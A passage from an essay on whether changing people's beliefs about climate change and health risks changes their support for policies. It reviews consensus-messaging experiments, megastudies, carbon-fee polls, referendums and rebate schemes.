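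The worldwide figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the two sources cited for it, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. People rated four statements, such as that climate change poses a serious threat to humanity, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 85.7. That doesn't mean that 85.7 percent of people believe in climate change, because everyone could have answered 85.7, or a seventh of them could have answered 0 and the rest 100. The same people gave nine climate policies, including higher carbon taxes, an average of 72.2.

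People who believe more strongly in climate change also tend to do more about it. Vlasceanu and colleagues gave participants a dull task that paid for real trees, and those with stronger beliefs or more support for climate policy planted more. But a 2016 meta-analysis of polls and academic studies by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues concluded that belief in climate change had only a small to moderate effect on willingness to act in climate-friendly ways.

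Even a strong correlation would only be static constraint, since patient and public-spirited people may both believe more and plant more trees.

### The gateway belief model

The belief that researchers have tried hardest to change is about scientists. At least 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but much of the public thinks they are more divided. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that correcting this mistake sets off a chain of changes, which they call the *gateway belief model*:

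1. A message about the consensus raises a person's estimate of how far scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate makes the person more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes them worry more.
3. Stronger belief and worry increase support for action.

They tested it on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, people in the treatment groups saw one of several versions of the consensus message. These are the averages for the whole sample:

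| Scale from 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Worry | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

Support for action started out higher than worry because of how it was measured. Respondents said whether people should be doing more or less about climate change, and they could answer "more" without having to give anything up.

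Van der Linden and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link. For every extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points, belief that humans cause it by 0.15 and worry by 0.07. Each point of those two beliefs then added 0.07 and 0.13 points of worry respectively, so the total effect on worry was

0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13 ≈ 0.10.

Support rose by 0.08 points for each point of either belief and by 0.19 for each point of worry. An extra point of perceived agreement therefore raised support by

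0.12 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04.

The messages raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group, so the whole chain adds about half a point of support on a 100-point scale. The model includes no other way for the messages to affect support. Even if every participant had learned the correct figure, the average estimate would have risen by only 30 points, from 67 to 97, and support by about 1.2 points. Most of the 1.7-point rise in the table must have another explanation. Perhaps people became keener on climate action after answering a survey about it.

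An effect that passes through intermediate steps like this is called an *indirect effect*. The experiment only partly shows that it is causal. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, so the message caused the rise in perceived agreement, but they did not randomly assign the later steps. People whose estimates rose more also tended to become more worried and more supportive. One change may have caused the next, or some people may respond to any hint about what answers the researchers want by moving all their answers up together. The same problem arose with messages about terrorism.

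Dan Kahan and other early critics pointed out that years of publicity about the consensus had barely changed what the public thought scientists believed. They also expected people to resist a message that clashed with their politics. Van der Linden and colleagues instead found that Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, though Republicans had more room to change their views. Van der Linden's team blamed the slow progress on campaigns that reached too few people and on organised efforts to spread doubt. Misinformation can reduce perceived agreement. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM food safety* (2018) describes experiments in which people saw less agreement after reading news stories that gave sceptics too much space, or after watching a conspiracy video.

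The model has had less success with vaccines. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* (2024), consensus messages had no significant effect on belief, worry or policy support in 10 of 12 tests, and the two significant effects didn't form a pattern.

### The test in 27 countries

Most experiments on the climate consensus took place in the United States. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online on six continents. A third of them read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third also read that 88 percent agree it is a crisis, and the rest read an unrelated message. These are the effects of the 97 percent message alone:

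| Outcome | Effect size (d) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The effect is smaller on outcomes less closely related to the message's content. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no difference to worry or support for action, perhaps because people already knew fairly accurately how many scientists think so.

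The gateway model predicts an effect about as small as the one in the bottom row, so that result doesn't refute it. If answers about support have a standard deviation of 25 points, the half-point rise implied by the American study is an effect size of 0.02. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that with the usual test, and this one had about 3,500. The researchers' own analysis found the data only 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had a small one, which is very weak evidence for no effect. They also didn't measure people's beliefs beforehand, so they couldn't test the model's causal chain.

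It hardly matters to a campaigner who is right, because a message about the consensus won't win a vote on a fuel tax whether its effect on support is zero or half a point.

The sample was unusually well educated and interested in the subject. Two-thirds had a university degree, and the average participant already thought that 85 percent of scientists agreed, so the message could raise the average estimate by at most 12 points. Participants who started with lower estimates changed them more, including those on the right and those with little trust in climate scientists. But among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left changed theirs more. This fits the example of the two neighbours described earlier, who hear the same scientists but trust them to different degrees.

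### Dividing one effect by another

The effect on support (*d* = 0.02) was about a fifth of the effect on belief that humans cause climate change (*d* = 0.10). This ratio is only a rough guide to how much of a change in belief carries through to support, because *d* divides each change by the standard deviation of people's answers. Suppose a message raises belief by 2 points and support by 1, so that half of the change carries through. If the standard deviation is 10 points for belief and 25 for support, the effect sizes are 0.2 and 0.04, and their ratio is a fifth instead of a half.

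The estimate is also very uncertain. Support may have changed by anything from −0.03 to 0.08, so even if the effect on belief was exactly 0.10, the ratio could be anywhere from −0.3 (a mild backlash) to 0.8 (nearly complete carry-through). The ratio is also valid only if the message affected support solely by changing that one belief, but it changed several. None of these beliefs is quite the driver's premise, because a person can accept that humans are warming the planet without thinking it serious.

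Carry-through from belief to support for action is easier to detect when a message changes belief more. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025), American climate sceptics read a single news article, either about climate change or about another topic, such as space exploration. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the consensus message on any personal belief. In a separate group asked beforehand to predict the effect, sceptics expected the climate articles to backfire on people like themselves, and climate advocates expected them to have no effect.

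Support for climate policy, plans to live more sustainably and real donations didn't detectably change. With 935 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of belief on support. If support had risen 0.3 times as much as belief, the effect would have been only about 0.07. Policy support did rise among the milder sceptics, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

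### Trees in 63 countries

The survey by Vlasceanu and colleagues was also a *megastudy*, a large experiment that tests many messages against the same outcomes. Researchers around the world proposed messages, and the team chose 11, each designed to take about five minutes at most. The control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then rated their beliefs and support for policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the emissions saved by eating less meat and dairy.

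In the last task, participants could plant trees by working through up to eight pages of numbers and picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page funded one real tree, for a total of 333,333.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer to home | +2.3 |
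| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | +2.6 |
| Willing to share the fact (percentage points) | Gloomy warnings about the consequences | +12.1 |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | None | No increase |

Sharing a fact online is the easiest action on this list, and the messages affected it most. About half of the messages reduced tree planting, including all three named in the table.

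The letter raised support for climate policies more than any other message, but people who wrote it planted fewer trees than the control group. Within the control group and every message group, people who supported climate policies more also planted more trees. From that correlation alone, one would have expected the letter to increase tree planting. The letter is a clear example of static constraint without the matching dynamic constraint.

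Tiredness could explain much of this. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have just written a letter may not want to look at numbers. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the time each message took, five of the other messages increased planting, including the one about scientific consensus, but some messages still reduced it. The messages also had limited room to increase planting, because 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages.

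Another possibility is moral licensing, but this is doubtful because experiments designed to detect it mostly don't find it. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt it because supporters planted more trees. That is weaker evidence, since a generous person might support more policies and plant more trees than a selfish one even if both felt licensed to do a little less.

The messages strengthened belief most among people who were unsure about climate change. They raised policy support most among people who already believed in it and, apart from the letter, had little effect on sceptics.

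### The most-cited messages

The messages in that megastudy came from an open call, which may have missed better ones. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) first ran five replications of three well-known strategies, involving 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that any of them was persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans in a registered report.

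Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst, which campaigns against scientific misinformation, the most successful one described the scientific consensus and warned readers about attempts to fake a debate over it. A message about keeping American land pure also did well. The messages worked about equally well on members of both parties.

None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes. This doesn't rule out that some reduced donations, as several reduced tree planting.

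*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. The researchers tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, while a control group watched a video about tying knots. They focused less on beliefs than on advocacy, such as signing a petition, writing to a politician or joining a march.

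The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and help them form close connections with others. People were then asked to write about such experiences. This raised public advocacy, such as joining marches and sharing videos, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy, such as signing petitions, by 6.

Many of these actions were only promises, and the control group's answers suggest that people would break many of them. In that group, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march, but only 22 percent reported signing up for a newsletter, which takes much less effort.

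The researchers therefore looked separately at two actions, writing to politicians and donating money. Describing climate action as patriotic had the largest effect on letters, raising the share of people who wrote one from 41 percent to about 47 percent. A message about keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred had the largest effect on donations, raising them by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers supplied the money for these donations, so giving cost participants less than an ordinary donation would.

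The donation result is hard to reconcile with the other megastudy, in which every message failed, including one about purity. The purity message here may have been more effective because it also asked people to write down their thoughts, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. When the researchers contacted people again two weeks later, they found no lasting effects of any message, but only a quarter replied, so they could have missed smaller effects.

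### Whether a missing link explains the difference

The consensus message that the problem is real barely affects support for action, while telling people about successful campaigns, which shows them that action works, had some of the largest effects in any of these experiments. Perhaps most people already accept that the problem is real but lack a linking premise, such as "we can do something about it".

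The driver's original benchmark gives a reason to expect this. There, becoming 0.05 more confident that climate change is serious raised support for the tax by only 0.015. Now suppose a message instead strengthens the link, so that the tax's chance of deserving support if climate change is serious rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The change in support depends on how far the driver already accepts the premise. For a driver who is 90 percent sure that climate change is serious, support rises by

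0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045,

which is three times as much. For a sceptic who is only 20 percent sure, it rises by 0.01, less than the message about the premise would achieve. So if the hypothesis is right, messages about the link should work best on people who are already worried.

Comparing the two messages can't test this, because they differ in too many other ways. The consensus message was a short statement, and the researchers measured support for public action. The message about campaigns included a writing exercise, and the researchers measured actions such as sharing a video. A fairer comparison would use messages from the same experiment, or from experiments that measured similar outcomes.

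Sinclair and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they measured the link. They assigned 7,624 American adults, all of whom said they believed in climate change, to a control group or one of 17 exercises. They then asked participants how much they intended to do about it, from eating less meat to volunteering, and how much they thought each action would help if many people did it.

Thirteen exercises made people think the actions would help more, but only six made people intend to do more. Learning how much various actions reduce emissions strengthened the belief that they would help, as designed, but had no effect on intentions. Working out one's carbon footprint had the same result. The exercise that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves in a bad future caused by climate change. It made them angrier and more afraid but no more convinced that the actions would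 help.

| Message | What it supplied | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus (Većkalov and colleagues) | Premise | Slightly stronger beliefs, no detectable change in support | Yes |
| News articles for sceptics (Tohidi and colleagues) | Premise | Stronger belief, no detectable change in overall support or donations | Yes, weakly |
| Campaigns succeed and feel good (Goldwert and colleagues) | Link and a personal reward | Advocacy up by 6 to 10 points | Yes |
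| Individual actions add up (Goldwert and colleagues) | Link | Less effective than the message with a reward | Partly |
| How much each action helps (Sinclair and colleagues) | Link | People thought actions would help more but didn't plan to do more | No |
| Imagining a bad future (Sinclair and colleagues) | Premise | People planned to do more but didn't think it would help more | No |
| Keeping nature pure (Goldwert and colleagues) | A moral value | Largest effect on donations | No |

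The simple form of the hypothesis fails, because people's belief that action works and their plans to act can each increase without the other. The evidence that the message about campaigns worked by persuading people that they could make a difference is also mixed. An exploratory analysis by Goldwert and colleagues suggested that this belief was the main reason the message succeeded, but in their follow-up experiments the hopeful facts and happy feelings worked better together than either did alone.

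A defender of the hypothesis could answer that Sinclair's exercises supplied the wrong link. Learning that it would help if millions of people ate less meat is no reason to give up burgers if you expect nobody else to, and a message about successful campaigns addresses that doubt. This reply is reasonable, but the promise of happiness could also count as a linking premise, since it makes acting seem worthwhile, and so could a message about purity. If every message that works is assumed to have supplied a missing link, no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

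Evidence for the prediction about who responds is mixed. In the study of 63 countries, messages raised policy support mostly among people who already believed in climate change, as predicted. Goldwert and colleagues found that, among Democrats, the message about campaigns did the most to increase public and political advocacy, while most messages had little effect on Republicans. But the megastudy of the most-cited messages found that the effects hardly differed between the parties. Democrats may also respond more readily to any message in favour of climate action, regardless of its content.

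The best evidence for a missing link remains the video experiment by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in which explaining the policies raised support more than describing the effects of climate change. The policy video supplied links specific to the policies that people then judged, whereas the efficacy messages in the megastudies were about action in general. A driver can feel inspired by a successful protest and still think a fuel tax is unfair. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message that explained a carbon tax, a ban on new petrol cars and a green building programme, and they don't list it among their most effective. But they measured advocacy in general, not support for those three policies, and a message that names a tax also risks solution aversion. A campaigner who wants votes for a particular tax would do better to explain that tax than to tell people they can make a difference together.

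## Climate change: support when the policy has a price

A campaigner who explains the fuel tax properly has to say what it costs. Most of the climate questions so far let people support action without being told how much it would cost, so the answers can't show how many would still support it if they knew.

AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a price in the question. In September 2025 it asked 3,154 American adults to suppose that Congress was going to impose a fee on carbon to combat climate change, and that this would raise their household's monthly energy costs by a stated amount. Chance decided which of six amounts each person saw. AP-NORC had asked the same question in earlier years:

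| Added cost per month | Support, 2021 (%) | Support, 2024 (%) | Support, 2025 (%) | Neither, 2025 (%) | Oppose, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52 | 45 | 38 | 22 | 40 |
| $10 | 35 | 37 | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| $20 | 37 | 34 | 29 | 28 | 42 |
| $40 | 32 | 29 | 24 | 27 | 48 |
| $75 | 27 | 25 | 18 | 29 | 53 |
| $100 | 31 | 25 | 22 | 31 | 47 |

(About 500 people saw each price in 2025, so the apparent recovery at $100 is probably chance.)

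In the same 2025 survey, 73 percent said that climate change is happening, so at least about a third of Americans accepted this but didn't support the fee even at $1 a month. Nearly all of them must have been able to afford $12 a year.

The size of the fee mattered less than one might expect. Support fell by 16 points when the fee rose from $1 to $100. But 56 percent of the same sample supported a tax that companies must pay on the carbon they emit, 18 points more than supported the $1 fee. Companies would pass at least some of that tax on to their customers, so the two policies may not differ much in who ends up paying. Mentioning the household's bill seems to reduce support about as much as raising it from $1 to $100 does.

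Some people may have refused the $1 because they didn't believe it would stay at $1. That would be a sensible worry about a new tax, and it would explain why the stated amount had so little influence.

The wording matters too. The Washington Times (2019) reported responses to an earlier version of the question, in which 57 percent would have voted for a $1 monthly fee on their electricity bill, but only 28 percent for a $10 fee. The $10 figure is close to the 2025 one, while the $1 figure is 19 points higher than in 2025. Opinion may have changed in between, but the later question also covered heating and petrol, and it let people say they neither supported nor opposed the law.

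AP-NORC repeated the survey with 3,424 adults in July 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Petrol prices had risen sharply that year. *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate*, from the university's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports that the average American would pay about $29 a month to combat climate change, the lowest inflation-adjusted figure in a decade. It also reports that most Americans are unwilling to pay a monthly carbon fee, while 62 percent want companies to pay a carbon tax.

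An average of $29 sounds incompatible with a majority that won't pay, but a few generous people can produce it. In 2025, 22 percent supported the fee at $100. If they meant it, and if everyone else would have paid nothing at all, the average would still have been

0.22 × $100 = $22.

A charity could raise a lot of money from people like these, but a tax needs votes, and someone willing to pay $100 has no more votes than someone willing to pay nothing.

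### One percent of income

The best-known global survey had much more encouraging results. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk (2024) asked people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. The survey included close to 130,000 interviews, according to the project's own site, IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. The researchers told Carbon Brief that 69 percent said yes, as did a majority in 114 of the countries (Evans 2024, *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*). In the richest fifth of countries, the average was 62 percent.

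The obvious comparison is between 69 percent worldwide and 18 percent of Americans at $75 a month, but it's unfair in several ways. Americans are less willing than most. Clean Energy Wire's *Asians more prepared to spend on climate protection than Europeans* puts the United States, Canada and Russia in the range from 40 to 49 percent. For an American household on a middling income of about $84,000 a year, 1 percent is about $70 a month. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and in 2021 AP-NORC found 27 percent support at $75, with 53 percent opposed. The rest mostly chose the middle option, which the global survey didn't offer. Without them, support is

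27 / (27 + 53) ≈ 34 percent.

So a 51-point gap shrinks to between 6 and 15 points once the country, year, approximate amount and answer options match. Only 226 people saw the $75 price in 2021, so even the remaining gap is uncertain.

The remaining difference probably has to do with the policy. "Contribute" sounds voluntary, and "to fight global warming" implies that the money will do that, which is the linking premise many people doubt. A fee imposed by Congress raises questions about who will collect and spend it and whether other people will pay. Andre and colleagues told Evans that support for a particular policy depends on whether people think it's effective and fair and on who backs it, so we can't simply read their result as support for a carbon tax.

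Nobody in either survey paid anything, and people can give strange answers when they don't have to pay. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered American voters about Second World War-style rationing of gas, meat and energy to fight climate change, and 36 percent were in favour, a larger share than supported AP-NORC's $10 fee. It's hard to believe that a third of American voters would accept such rationing in practice.

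Researchers have tried to find out whether people exaggerate their support for climate action. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2022), American adults made a donation decision with real money instead of stating what they would do. Researchers have checked more directly whether people exaggerate their support for a proposed global limit on emissions that would share the revenue equally among everyone in the world. More than half of Americans supported it in a survey, even after learning that it would cost a typical American about $85 a month. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) summarizes tests of whether such support is genuine. In one, a *list experiment*, people said how many policies on a list they supported without saying which, so they had no reason to exaggerate.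 Researchers estimated support for the global scheme by comparing answers for lists with and without it, and found no sign that people had been trying to look good. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition.

People seem to be sincere when they answer these surveys. But they were told that every country would take part in the global scheme and that it would meet its climate goal. In a real campaign, opponents would dispute both claims.

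### Concern, fairness and personal loss

If most people are concerned about climate change, concern can't strongly predict who supports a climate tax. A 2022 meta-analysis by Magnus Bergquist and colleagues combined 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants, to compare 15 possible predictors of support for climate taxes and laws. The most important were how fair and how effective people thought the policy was. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, and demographic factors such as age and income were weakly related or almost unrelated to it.

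Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 20 countries. Support depended on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, hurt poorer households, or leave their own household worse off. People's beliefs about their own losses can differ from their actual losses, but circumstances also mattered to some extent, as people with good public transport nearby were more favourable to climate policies. A driver with no bus service has a reason to dislike fuel taxes that learning about climate change doesn't remove.

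These are correlations, and people may call a tax unfair because they already oppose it. Concern may also matter more than its correlation suggests, since hardly anyone would support a carbon tax if they thought the climate was fine.

Doubts about effectiveness, fairness and cost may share a cause. In a 2022 review of research on carbon taxes, Malcolm Fairbrother attributed opposition largely to political distrust, according to a summary by CSSN, a network of social scientists who study climate politics. A driver who distrusts the government has a reason to doubt that the tax will work, that the poor will get their rebate and that the rate will stay low. A campaigner who convinces the driver on one of these points will still have to address the others.

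### Two votes in Washington State

In November 2016, Washington State held a real vote on the kind of policy covered in the surveys. The proposal was a carbon tax of $15 per ton that would soon rise to $25 and then increase slowly. Its designers hoped to win over conservatives by returning the money, mainly through a lower sales tax and payments to low-income working families. It lost, with 41 percent in favour.

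In 2018 a different coalition proposed a carbon fee that would start at $15 per ton and fund clean energy, forests and communities affected by pollution. Oil companies paid for most of the opposing campaign, which cost more than $30 million. Voters rejected this proposal too, with 43 percent in favour.

Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor compared the votes with survey support for carbon taxes. They estimated that the campaigns in Washington reduced support by about 20 percentage points, enough to turn a comfortable win into a defeat. They attributed opposition in the average precinct to resistance to higher energy prices. Ideology accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the vote between precincts.

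Conservative areas preferred the 2016 version, and liberal areas preferred the one from 2018. A voter who thinks government wastes money wants the revenue back, while a voter who cares most about emissions wants it spent on reducing them. Because each design won over some people and put off others, it is hard to find a single missing step that would lead everyone from the premise to the policy. Anderson and colleagues predicted that both measures would also have failed in other states.

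A fall of 20 points doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier supporters were insincere. They gave their opinion before anyone had argued the other side. Some of what the campaigns told them was misleading, but it was true that petrol would cost more, and a person who learns this can change their mind without being inconsistent.

In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised levies on fuel and taxed flights. Two years later, 59 percent approved a law that committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new taxes. Voters had presumably not become much more worried about climate change in the meantime, though the war in Ukraine had given them another reason to want less imported gas.

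### Rebates that people didn't believe in

France planned to raise its fuel taxes in January 2019 by about 6.5 cents per litre for diesel and 3 cents for petrol. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts in protest, and within weeks the government cancelled the rise.

The standard advice after such a revolt is to return the tax revenue to the public. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre tested that advice on about 3,000 French people in early 2019. They described a further carbon tax whose revenue would go back to every adult in equal payments of €110 a year. Seventy percent rejected it and 10 percent approved. They estimated that about 70 percent of households would gain money from the scheme, but only 14 percent of respondents thought their own household would.

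The two researchers then estimated whether each person would gain or lose financially, based on details such as how they heated their home and how much they drove, and told them the result. Opponents of the tax tended to dismiss estimates that they would gain, and few people were persuaded. But by comparing similar people on either side of a cut-off, Douenne and Fabre estimated that those who were persuaded they wouldn't lose became about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax.

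Douenne and Fabre say that their results fit distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning, and their survey can't be used to separate these explanations. I give distrust a good deal of weight. The fuel tax that had just set off the roundabout protests came with no such payment, and most of its revenue went into the general budget. French drivers therefore had some reason to doubt a researcher who told them that the next fuel tax would make them richer.

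From 2019, Canada's federal government charged for carbon in fuel in provinces without a strict enough scheme of their own. It returned about 90 percent of the money to households, so people there did not have to take the rebate on trust. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who gives parliament independent financial analysis, estimated that most households got back more than they paid in the charge.

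Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the charge. Many didn't know they received a rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. Telling people the true amount didn't increase their support, and it may have reduced support among Conservative voters. Part of the problem may be that people paid the charge every time they filled up, while the rebate was a line in their annual tax return until quarterly deposits began in 2022.

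On 1 April 2025, less than three weeks after Mark Carney became prime minister, his government cut Canada's consumer carbon charge to zero. The opposition had campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and an election was coming. Carney kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters, which most voters never see on a bill. Because there was no referendum, the removal is evidence of what politicians thought voters would punish, and only indirect evidence of what voters wanted.

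Canadians don't seem to notice a tax cut much either. Ottawa suspended a separate tax on petrol and diesel in the summer of 2026. In September, Abacus Data's *National Omnibus Survey Questions* (2026) found that 19 percent of 2,762 adults thought this had improved their household's finances and 67 percent thought it had made no difference. (The question began by telling them that petrol had kept getting dearer anyway, which can't have helped.)

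In the same survey, 76 percent supported a tax on the excess profits of oil and gas companies, with the money used to lower people's energy bills. Even among Conservative voters, 65 percent were in favour. The poll was for a climate group, and respondents were told that American-owned companies would be making billions, but the pattern is similar to AP-NORC's, with much more support for a tax when somebody else appears to be paying it.

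### Whether small measures displace large ones

If a fuel tax is too much to ask for, a campaigner could start with something easier, such as saving energy at home. The risk is that people will think the easy measure is enough.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government urged households to save electricity. In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, published in 2017, Seth Werfel randomly assigned some participants to report the energy-saving steps they had taken. These participants were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions than people who hadn't been asked, and the difference was larger among those who had taken more steps.

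Werfel's other results suggest a different explanation for this apparent moral licensing. People who had listed their actions gave more weight to what individuals do compared with government regulation, and thought energy and the environment less important as an issue. They may have concluded that the problem was partly solved, which weakens the premise, without feeling that their good deeds entitled them to do less.

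David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) studied how a small government measure affects support for a carbon tax. The measure was a *nudge*, a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose. It would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax fell when the nudge was also on offer, even though people could have supported both.

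Hagmann and colleagues suspected that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. They therefore told some participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax. Among these participants, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the nudge as much as before.

Someone can make this mistake while reasoning quite well. Take the driver after the documentary, who is 90 percent sure that climate change is serious and gives the tax a 0.7 chance of deserving support if it is. Suppose the offer of a painless alternative lowers that chance to 0.6. Support then falls by

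0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

with no change in concern about the climate. The campaigner's argument has always needed a premise that nothing cheaper would do the job, and the nudge makes this premise look false. When the driver learns that the nudge does very little, the premise is restored.

Small measures don't always displace support for larger ones. In 2021 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported that focusing people on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. The experiments record people's views minutes after they hear about a small measure, so they can't show whether a country that adopts one spends the next ten years avoiding a larger one. Critics mostly fear this long-term effect.

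### Starting small on purpose

*Policy sequencing* means choosing early policies that make later, stricter ones easier to pass. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner set out the case for it in 2017. A government first subsidises solar panels and wind turbines. Manufacturers get better at making them, so prices fall, and the companies and workers who now depend on these technologies lobby for more. When the government later puts a price on carbon, people have cleaner alternatives to switch to and the policy has influential supporters.

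Sequencing differs from the foot-in-the-door technique, which tries to change how people see themselves. Sequencing changes the facts that the linking premises describe, so it can work even if people's opinions are no more consistent than before. A driver who rejected the fuel tax because electric cars cost too much may accept it once they become affordable. But about 80 percent of Americans told AP-NORC in 2026 that the price of an electric car was too high, according to EPIC.

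Manuel Linsenmeier and colleagues found in 2022 that large economies had usually adopted a series of other climate policies before they priced carbon. This order fits the idea that earlier policies help carbon pricing get adopted, but doesn't prove it, because countries where people care more about the climate are likely to adopt more policies of every kind.

Stockholm's congestion charge is better evidence that acceptance can follow a costly policy. In January 2006, the city began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter or leave the centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. About a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand, but 53 percent of the city's voters backed it in a referendum that September, and about 70 percent of residents supported it five years later. Edinburgh and Manchester held referendums on proposed charges without a trial first, in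 2005 and 2008, and about three-quarters or more of voters in each city rejected them.

In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. In Siena College polls, opponents in the city clearly outnumbered supporters shortly before the charge began, but within a few months more city voters wanted to keep it than to end it. The question had changed from whether to start the charge to whether to end it, and by then Donald Trump was trying to end it, which probably made it more popular with New York's Democrats.

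People may start to support a charge because they see that it works and costs them less than they feared, or because they get used to it and lose interest in opposing it. Stockholm's drivers could see that the roads were emptier, so they had good reason to change their minds about whether the charge worked. Experience with a charge doesn't always win it a majority, though. Support also rose in Gothenburg after the city introduced a charge in 2013, but 57 percent voted against it in a referendum the following year, and the city kept it despite the result.

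Washington State's experience was similar to Stockholm's. After the two defeats, its legislature passed a law that makes large polluters and fuel suppliers buy permits for their emissions. The law took effect in 2023, and petrol prices rose. Opponents put a repeal on the ballot in November 2024, but 62 percent voted to keep the law, which by then was funding buses, ferries and other projects that repeal would have threatened. The state's voters thus kept a carbon price after twice rejecting one, although this time the price was hidden in the cost of permits and the law's defenders had the larger campaign budget.

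A carbon price can also gain acceptance and later lose it. British Columbia began taxing the carbon in fuel in 2008 despite strong opposition, and within a few years polls showed majority support. The province abolished the tax in 2025, on the same day that the federal government cut its own carbon charge to zero.

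## Public health: from perceived risk to behaviour and support for restrictions

If people ever act on an unwelcome premise, we would expect them to do so when the danger is to themselves. Quitting smoking protects the smoker's own lungs, whereas paying a fuel tax mostly protects strangers.

However, the premise that smoking is dangerous has two different implications, that smokers should quit and that the government should restrict smoking. To accept the first, a smoker has to believe that the danger applies to them, that quitting would reduce it and that they could manage to quit. To support a ban on smoking in pubs, a voter has to believe that the ban would work, and either that smoke harms other people or that the state may protect smokers from themselves. People can consistently accept one implication and reject the other. For example, a smoker may quit and still think that banning smoking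 in pubs is not the government's role. A non-smoker can also support the ban without giving anything up.

### Making people feel at risk

Psychologists call a person's sense of how likely and how bad a danger is, together with the feelings it causes, their *risk appraisal*. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, pooled experiments that had raised it. These are the average effects:

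| What the experiments raised | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appraisal | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Risk appraisal, belief that the recommended action works, and confidence in being able to do it | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The first row means that about 59 percent of people made to feel more at risk behaved more safely than the average person in the comparison group, and the second row means that about 67 percent did. The experiments assigned the messages randomly, so the messages caused these changes. Worry may not be the only reason they worked, since a leaflet about a disease can also remind people to book an appointment.

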